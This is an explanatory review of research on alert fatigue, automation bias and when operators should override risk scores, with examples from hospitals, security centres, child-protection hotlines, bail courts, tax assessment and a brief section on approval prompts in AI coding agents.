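Security teams also receive many alerts that are correct but need no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. They found that many alarms that analysts call false are "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, an alarm may report that someone is scanning the network for weaknesses when that person is the company's own security tester.

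The detector is working correctly in these cases but lacks information about the organisation, such as who is allowed to run a scan and when, so a more accurate detector would not remove these alarms. The same is true of a drug interaction alert for a patient who has taken both drugs safely for years. The study was based on what practitioners said about their work, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

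At one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to a measurement cited in Ndichu and colleagues' 2026 survey of research on alert screening. At one minute per alert, an analyst would spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, reviewing alerts for each one linked to an attack.

Ndichu and colleagues propose detecting alert fatigue by three measures: harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, alerts that nobody decides on, and a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The third measure would work badly at this centre because real attacks are so rare. An analyst who read carefully at the start of a shift, making a few mistakes, but dismissed every alert by the end would finish with an accuracy of 99.99%. The centre would do better to track the share of real attacks that analysts catch, though it would probably have to add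 simulated attacks to have enough to measure.

Little research has tested remedies on working analysts. Ndichu and colleagues grade the 87 main studies in their survey by how realistic the setting was, and only a few reach the top grade, which requires evidence from real operations. They separate peer-reviewed trials with analysts from vendor or preprint evidence, but both can receive the top grade because it doesn't measure independence.

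Many of the best-known figures on alert volumes and backlogs come from surveys by companies that sell security software. These surveys are weak evidence because the company benefits if the problem looks large, and it often chooses the questions and the respondents. Respondents also usually estimate their false alarms from memory, and some may count benign triggers as false alarms while others do not. Such surveys can show that analysts are unhappy with their alerts, but a security centre should use its own records to decide how many alerts to remove.

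### Sorting alerts by severity

In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same source of interaction alerts. One tiered alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

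The first hospital did not allow doctors to override the most severe alerts, so the 100% doesn't show what doctors would have chosen. The 34% at the second hospital may be more informative. Doctors there accepted the most severe alerts over three times as often as alerts in general, so they could tell them apart to some extent without help from the display. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and the study did not measure whether interactions in the lower tiers harmed patients.

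An alert that doctors cannot easily override can cause harm. In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* also describes this case. About one in 50 of the 194 alerts delayed necessary treatment. For each delay, the alert prevented about 21 risky combinations, but most of those would probably have done no harm.

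### Removing alerts and silencing repeats

Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. The share they accepted therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%. This could happen without any change in their behaviour if the hospital removed only alerts they would have overridden. Removing those alerts still saves time, but to show that it reduces fatigue, a hospital would need to find that pharmacists respond better to the remaining alerts.

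Silencing repeats would remove about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in the New York data. It would probably also remove some that clinicians would have accepted. After an override, they accepted 12% of repeated reminders but only 0.1% of repeated drug alerts. Silencing repeats after an override therefore seems well suited to drug alerts but poorly suited to vaccination reminders, which a doctor may override simply because the patient came about something more urgent.

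Acceptance is an imperfect measure of the harm from silencing repeated alerts, since some of the drug alerts that clinicians overrode again may have been right. A patient's condition can also change. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests silencing repeated alerts about certain painkillers for a year, but a patient who tolerates a painkiller in January may have failing kidneys by June. A safer rule would end the silence when a relevant test result or prescription changes. Silencing alerts is much more harmful for fast-moving conditions. In the Tufts simulation described earlier, silencing sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first one made the model barely better than guessing.

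For some types of monitor alarm, a short delay would remove most of the unneeded alarms. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for changes in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate a poor blood supply if they last at least a minute. Only 9% of the 6,196 alarms lasted longer than that, so waiting a minute would have removed the rest and delayed those 9% by a minute. A 30-second wait before every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have removed 93% of the true alarms, but it would also have delayed help in all 12 life-threatening cases.

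### Fitting alerts to the patient

Doctors in the Boston intensive care units overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. The researchers suggested this was because these alerts were the most specific to the patient. The hospital's experience with its other alerts also suggests that more specific alerts are overridden less. It had spent years adjusting the alerts in its own software, and lost those adjustments when it moved to a commercial system in 2015. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the commercial system, with alerts increasing about fivefold. Many of the new kidney alerts concerned potassium or magnesium, which the old system had not flagged.

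Nobody seems to have measured whether the old system's adjustments hid alerts that mattered. Wong, Wright and colleagues checked 43 overridden alerts about contraindicated drug pairs and found no harm, but by the rule of three the true rate of harm could still be as high as 7%. Doctors had also seen these alerts, so the check doesn't measure harm from alerts that the adjustments hid.

Alarm settings on bedside monitors can also be adjusted for each patient. One San Francisco patient had a constantly irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute. The monitor's limit was 130, and it produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising this patient's limit to 150 and replacing the irregular-rhythm alarm with a silent message would have stopped most of them. Raising the limit for everyone is riskier. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* points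 out that hospitals have widened their limits without follow-up data on whether this is safe.

### Pop-ups and quiet alerts

Quiet alerts interrupt nobody, but clinicians may not act on them. In the Vanderbilt suicide-screening trial described earlier, the pop-up produced one more documented assessment than the quiet alert for every five or six interruptions. The trial could not measure how many cases were missed because an alert was quiet.

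The pop-up's advantage might shrink if a hospital used pop-ups for everything. Vanderbilt's model flagged about one encounter in 13, whereas the New York clinicians got about three reminders at every visit. Other trials offer little evidence on this. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision-support software, of which 96 tested alerts and 80 tested alerts that interrupted the user. Only 14 included any measure of alert fatigue, and only six of the 106 trials mentioned whether the hospital already had other alerts. A new pop-up may work well in its trial but draw attention away from older alerts, which the trial would not detect.

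### Approval prompts in AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts, and it warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% has the same weakness as an override rate, because most of the actions may have been harmless and the users right to approve them. A company could check this by having an engineer review a random sample of approved actions, much as pharmacists review overrides. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that, in its own use, prompts fell by 84% when the agent was confined to a restricted area of the computer where it could work without asking. Both figures come from the company that sells the agent, and neither measures how many harmful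 actions users approved.

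## Over-reliance on the score

A user who approves every action a coding agent proposes may be tired of the prompts, or may trust the agent too much. The same person can trust a tool too much and also ignore its alerts, even though the two seem like opposites.

### When following a wrong score is a mistake

Over-reliance is following a score, or the absence of an alert, when the other evidence available should have led to a different decision. Following a score that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily over-reliance. Inspectors find no serious breach on three of every four visits to flagged workplaces. But if a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious breach is above 10%, they are right to go unless they know something else about the workplace that brings the chance below that.

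Suppose an inspector visited a workplace last month and found it in good order, so she puts the chance of a serious breach at 0.2%. An alert from the inspectorate's tool multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the chance to only 3.1%. If she goes back just because of the alert, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on a false or weak alert against better evidence.

An error of omission occurs when an inspector misses a case because the tool raised no alert. Suppose an inspector receives a credible tip-off about a workplace the tool hasn't flagged, and the tip-off alone puts the chance of a breach at 50%. The tool raises no alert for 20% of workplaces in breach and 95% of the others, so the lack of an alert multiplies the odds by 20/95, or about 0.21. The chance falls to 17%, which still justifies a visit. Both calculations assume that the tool had not already used the inspector's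 evidence. Automation bias covers both kinds of error.

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that an inspector who sees many false alerts but hardly any missed breaches may ignore the alerts and still relax about workplaces without one. Relaxing is reasonable for most of those workplaces, but the habit is harmful when a tip-off arrives about one of them, and almost nothing in her experience would have warned her against it.

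### Simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had its help responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted the reliable instruments in front of them.

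The research report *Automation* finds that, on all the events where the aid made no error, people with it did modestly better than people without it. So the computer did not necessarily make the students perform worse overall. Whether an aid is worth having depends partly on how often it fails.

Suppose nurses working alone catch 85% of real cases. With a tool, they catch 95% of the real cases it flags but only 60% of those it misses. If the tool flags 80% of real cases, the nurses catch 88% overall, so the tool helps despite the over-reliance. If it flags 60%, they catch 81% and would do better without it. The tool breaks even when it flags about 71% of real cases.

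Experience and responsibility don't reliably prevent these errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" evidence that had not been there. An organisation therefore can't rely on asking staff whether they check the evidence.

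### Radiologists given wrong ratings

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether radiologists would follow wrong advice about mammograms (breast X-rays). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

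| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two rates to 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 correctly, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying. They followed too many wrong suggestions and also gave the wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right.

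The wrong suggestions clearly influenced even very experienced radiologists. How much of this was over-reliance depends on what each group could have seen in the images without help. An inexperienced reader who has just watched a system get ten mammograms right has some reason to defer to it. The suggestions were also simulated, and real AI products may make fewer mistakes or less obvious ones.

In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage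 rests on only 30 ratings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, especially given the mammogram results.

Some studies measure automation bias in a way that exaggerates it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even though a trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI. If trainees choose a particular wrong answer 25% of the time without AI and 40% of the time when the AI suggests it, the AI accounts for 15 of those 40 percentage points.

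### How radiologists combine a probability with their own evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) measured how much weight radiologists give an AI's probabilities. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

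The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' own gave an AUROC of 0.88. But when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's without becoming more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't use, reduced their average error by 4%. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

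The average hides the fact that the AI's probabilities helped when they were very low, indicating that a condition was almost certainly absent, but did harm when they were in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give the wrong weight to each piece of evidence:

odds after seeing the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's probability)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

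A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule would have b and d both equal to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for what she already knew. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own judgement. An AI result that should have multiplied the odds by 16 only about doubled them.

The radiologists also treated the AI's probability as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, and the AI usually gives a 50% chance of it when an X-ray shows a certain kind of shadow. If a radiologist sees such a shadow and the AI gives only 30%, the score is evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate. She raises it instead because 30% is above the 15% average.

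Telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not correct this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be better to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its output. The calculation depends on the AI used, an academic model from 2019 that was given only the X-ray. A newer model that was more often both confident and right might help radiologists more. The radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

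### People and AI against the better of the two

Similar results appear outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

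People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when they were not as good as it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and others, which used the same experimental design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
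| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The hotel result shows too little reliance on the AI rather than too much. People would have gained four points by copying the AI every time, so they lost accuracy by rejecting its advice when it was right. When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, it can be a sign that they rely on it too little.

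The right comparison also depends on what an organisation could do instead. If the law or its own policy requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone. Comparing with the better of people alone and the AI alone makes sense only if the organisation could let the AI decide and knows in advance that the AI is better. The experiments predate most of today's AI systems. If newer systems outperformed people at more tasks and people kept overruling them as often, losses like the one in the hotel example would become more common.

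### Rare cases are easy to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without AI, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. In a mobile game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players missed 8% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

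The effect seems to occur mainly because people stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they say that a target is present. Demanding stronger evidence can be sensible. By the signal detection formula in the section on thresholds, someone who considers both errors equally bad should require a likelihood ratio of 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. But if missing a target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio at 1% prevalence is also 1, and anyone who demands more will miss targets worth catching.

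AI alerts can make this worse for the cases they don't flag. The inspectorate's base rate of serious breaches is 2%, but the rate among unflagged workplaces is only 0.4%. If people search less carefully when targets are rarer, an inspector who knows about the tool will probably check an unflagged workplace less carefully than she would without it.

Marks on the image reduce the low-prevalence effect only for the targets they highlight. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) reviews earlier experiments in which untrained volunteers searched mammograms for rare cancers. The volunteers found more cancers when a mark was in the right place. When the mark was in the wrong place or there was no mark, they missed more cancers than people who never saw marks. As with the nurses' tool, total misses can rise or fall depending on how many targets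 the software finds.

### Deciding before seeing the score

A remedy for over-reliance can reduce accuracy if it also makes people reject good advice. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A person who accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones decides 72 + 8 = 80 cases correctly. If a remedy makes the person accept only 75% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, over-reliance is halved, but the person decides only 60 + 14 = 74 cases correctly.

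Asking people to examine the case first seems to avoid this problem. In one of Kunar's experiments, volunteers either saw the marks together with the mammogram or had to search the mammogram before the marks appeared. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers, counting correct and incorrect marks combined, and did not raise more false alarms.

Making the marks optional worked less well. In another experiment, volunteers could ask for the marks after looking at the image, but they asked only 34% of the time, so in most cases the marks could neither mislead nor help them.

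People who search first may search less carefully if they know that marks will follow, treating the marks as a "safety net". Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image before they appeared than people who expected none. This may explain why the first look alone isn't as good as an unaided search, but in Kunar's experiment searching first and then seeing the marks still worked better than seeing them at once. The evidence comes from volunteers without medical training, in a task where one mammogram in ten contained a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening.

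### Pauses, explanations and warnings

In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but the designs that reduced it most were the least popular. Over-reliance here means accepting wrong advice, so a design that also led people to reject correct advice could still lower accuracy.

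A delay alone does little to help people find rare targets. Wolfe and others tried to make people search more thoroughly by preventing them from answering at once, but people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare (the low-prevalence effect). Someone who has already decided that an image contains no target may just wait until they can answer.

On average, explanations haven't helped, though they are popular with designers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between experiments that did and didn't show the AI's confidence. An explanation may help people spot a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion* raises a similar concern that generative AI's fluent language may suggest more confidence than is warranted. The review found no direct tests of this.

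Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations work only if people can learn when to believe them. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. In a typical experiment, participants saw 30 cases and never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

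| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and right answers | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanations only | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference is large, but none of the experiments randomly varied whether people learned the right answers, so something else may have caused it. Without explanations, learning the right answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had results for each case, and found that people learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Many operators get worse feedback than these participants did. For example, an inspector who skips an unflagged workplace never learns whether skipping it was right.

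Telling people that a tool makes mistakes has mixed results. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, warned some volunteers that marks on mammograms could cause them to miss a cancer. A mild warning had no effect. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both false alarms and the misses caused by wrong marks. The volunteers still benefited from correct marks, probably because a bright red box is hard to ignore.

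However, half the images in that experiment contained a target. When only a tenth did, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Agarwal's radiologists had seen figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output before they started. But an error rate describes average performance, and the radiologists struggled to decide how to use the AI's probability for the X-ray in front of them.

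### Planted test cases

Airport security systems in many countries insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that each one was a test. This measures how well screeners perform and may improve their performance by making weapons seem more common.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. About half the students also got 50 test trials, each containing a T, scattered among the ordinary ones, and saw the right answer after each test trial. The other students got 50 extra trials in a single block, and half of those trials contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when they had the extra trials than when they didn't. False alarms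 stayed below 2.2%.

Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, not just by giving feedback. The planted cases helped mainly when they resembled the real targets, so planting familiar attacks may do little to help security analysts notice new kinds of attack.

Planted cases also take time to check. If 10 of 1,000 cases are real, raising the apparent share from 1% to 10% requires about 100 planted ones. If misses then fell from 30% to 16%, in line with the baggage-screening figures, staff would find about 1.4 more real cases, or one for roughly every 70 extra checks. The extra checks may be worthwhile for cancers or bombs, but not for small errors in benefit claims.

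Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and others tried. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of them, but it also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

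These experiments tested people searching without AI, so they don't show whether planted cases reduce over-reliance. An organisation could find out by planting real cases its tool fails to flag and harmless cases it flags by mistake. It should also plant cases the tool gets right, because an operator who rejected every score would pass a test containing only the tool's mistakes.

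## When an operator should overrule the score, and what the law requires

An operator who rejects every score avoids over-relying on the tool but gets no benefit from it, so she needs to know when to override a score, either by dismissing an alert or by departing from the score's recommendation. An override helps only if she knows something relevant that the score leaves out, and if her reading of that information brings her closer to the truth than ignoring it would.

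### The override test

Suppose the inspectorate's tool gives a workplace a 25% chance of being in serious breach. That is above the 10% cut-off from the section on thresholds, so the workplace deserves a visit. But the inspector knows that the owner scrapped the only dangerous machine last week. If scrapping such a machine is five times as common at safe workplaces as at ones in breach, the odds of a breach fall from 1:3 to 1:15, a chance of about 6%. That is below the cut-off, so she is right to skip the visit.

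Suppose instead that she knows only that the owner sounded cooperative on the phone. That might multiply the odds by four-fifths, which leaves a 21% chance. If she gives the call as much weight as the scrapped machine, she will skip a visit that she would have rightly made had she not called.

Even the scrapped machine is not a reason to override the score if the records the model uses already include it, because she would be counting it twice.

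### The arguments for discretion and for binding rules

The argument for discretion depends on operators noticing things that aren't in the model's inputs, such as a patient's grey face or the tone of a caller's voice. It also depends on them recognising when this information matters, giving it roughly the right weight, and using their discretion for the organisation's purposes rather than to save effort or avoid blame.

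A supporter of binding rules can accept that operators have information the score lacks. She argues that they misread it so often that bad overrides do more harm than good ones prevent, and that nobody can pick out the good ones in advance. (If someone could, the rule could allow only those.) She also has to assume that the score predicts what the organisation cares about, because a binding rule repeats any mistake about that in every case. Another advantage of a binding rule is that people in the same position get the same treatment, whoever handles their case.

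These premises are mostly empirical, and the field studies suggest that they hold in some workplaces and fail in others.

### Child-protection workers with a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores were wrong.

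De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used records of 11,802 referrals to see what staff did with the wrong scores. When the score shown was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled by mistake.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 band, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the underscored cases, compared with 15% of the others.

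This doesn't show that anyone noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated the underscored families more often, because their records looked worse. But staff did use the score, while continuing to read the files. After the launch, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, while the rate for cases that a correctly working model would label mandatory rose from 58% to 71%.

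The files held much of what the faulty queries had dropped, so the staff had information the score lacked. The study is good evidence that people can compensate for broken inputs, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a model that works. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to make the decision before there was a score. Staff hired after the score was introduced may not read the files as well.

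### Two randomised trials in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report their randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado (N = 4,681). Teams of about six social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random subset of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

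Access to the score reduced children's injury-related hospitalisations by 6 percentage points, or 29%, which implies a fall from about 21% to 15%. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more of them. The improvement did not come from following the score, since the teams did not investigate more of the children it rated as high risk.

Grimon and Mills used the teams' written notes to see what had changed. With the score available, teams paid more attention to what the caller had just reported, to which adult had custody and to all the children in the family. This was probably because the score summarised the family's history, so the teams could spend their few minutes on matters it left out. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases. This is close to an ideal case for discretion, because the teams added information that the model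 lacked.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided. Grimon and Mills estimated the best result such a rule could have achieved. The teams that had the score compared well with it, but the estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills are more confident that requiring an investigation above some score would not have helped, because the teams were good at spotting high-scoring children who would come to little harm.

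In a second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children with the highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. In this trial, unlike in the first, the benefit seems to have come from following the score more closely. A fall in referrals is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries, though, because a referral depends on someone making a report. Supervisors kept their discretion in this trial too, so neither trial shows that discretion is better than a rule, only that it can be better with a score than without one.

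### Bail judges whose overrides made things worse

It is hard to measure whether overrides improve decisions, because an operator who departs from the score may simply want a different threshold. In a fair comparison, the operator and the score dismiss the same number of cases. In the section on thresholds, the 300 lowest-scoring of the inspectorate's 650 alerts contained 15 breaches. Suppose inspectors instead dismiss 300 alerts they choose themselves, and these contain 40 breaches. If finding a breach is worth nine wasted visits, the results are as follows.

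| How the 300 alerts are chosen | Breaches missed | Share in breach | Gain compared with visiting all 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 15 | 5% | +150 |
| Inspectors' choice | 40 | 13% | −100 |
| At random | 74 | 25% | −440 |

The inspectors do better than chance, but the inspectorate would be better off if they dismissed nothing, and better still if they chose by score.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this kind of comparison for 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, based on a simple points system. By law, they could consider only whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

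Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. To address it, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how many defendants below any given score would have offended or missed court if all had been released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

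On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The result depends on the extrapolation. With only best-case and worst-case guesses about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the estimates changed little when Angelova and colleagues extended the trend in other ways or defined misconduct differently.

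Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence on release. The score doesn't include that earlier case, but the case is almost irrelevant to the current defendant.

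These judges also had little chance to learn anything useful, because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted under five minutes. A nurse who has been with a patient all night has far more to add, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to her.

### Officials who knew less than expected

The property-tax experiment in Dakar compared officials' own valuations with those of an algorithm and a mixture of the two. Knebelmann and colleagues measured the gap between each property's value on the tax roll and its market value. Compared with the officials' valuations, an algorithm that used only data gathered remotely cut the gap by 56%. The mixture, an algorithm that used satellite images and the features officials had recorded on site, cut it by 45%.

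The mixture did worse because officials entered some of the features wrongly. Their judgement affected the score only through these entries, and they had no power to override it.

The officials' valuations depended heavily on who made them, and differences between officials accounted for 34% of the variation in the gap. Officials undervalued expensive properties even in an exercise with photographs where they had nothing to gain, which suggests ignorance more than corruption. They also valued the same property 31% lower when told that the owner was retired.

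Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties. They also came much closer to the algorithm's performance when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, presumably because they could find out what it earned. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest discretion for the cheapest fifth and the remote-data algorithm for the rest. This is a sensible compromise between the two arguments because it gives officials discretion only where they have shown relevant knowledge.

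Their benchmark slightly favours the algorithm, because they calibrated the algorithm on valuations by the same kind of professional assessor. But the algorithm still beat the officials after being recalibrated on survey data. By contrast, the tax inspectors who outperformed a rule in the Senegalese audit experiment were highly skilled.

### Overrides that pursue another aim

Some overrides have nothing to do with prediction. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began to use a risk score in sentencing non-violent offenders, so that those with low scores could be diverted from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion. The score still influenced judges, as offenders just on the lenient side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be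 locked up than those just on the other side. But the total number locked up did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points.

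These overrides are errors if the only aim is to predict crime, but they may be correct as just punishment, and a sentencing judge is allowed to consider both. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A better model could not settle whether that trade-off is a good one.

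An organisation should settle this sort of disagreement openly and once. If it thinks youth should count in a defendant's favour, it can build that into the recommendation, so that leniency doesn't depend on which judge hears the case. Otherwise, frequent overrides can leave a reform with little effect. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled the default recommendation about two-thirds of the time, and the release rate rose by 4 percentage points instead of the 37 that full compliance would have produced (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018).

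### Telling good overrides from bad

A record of overrides is useful only if the reasons are specific enough to check. Someone can check whether "Owner scrapped the press on 3 March" is true and whether the model's data already included it, but they can't check "Professional judgement". Operators should write the reason down when they decide, because people tend to remember their evidence differently once they know the outcome.

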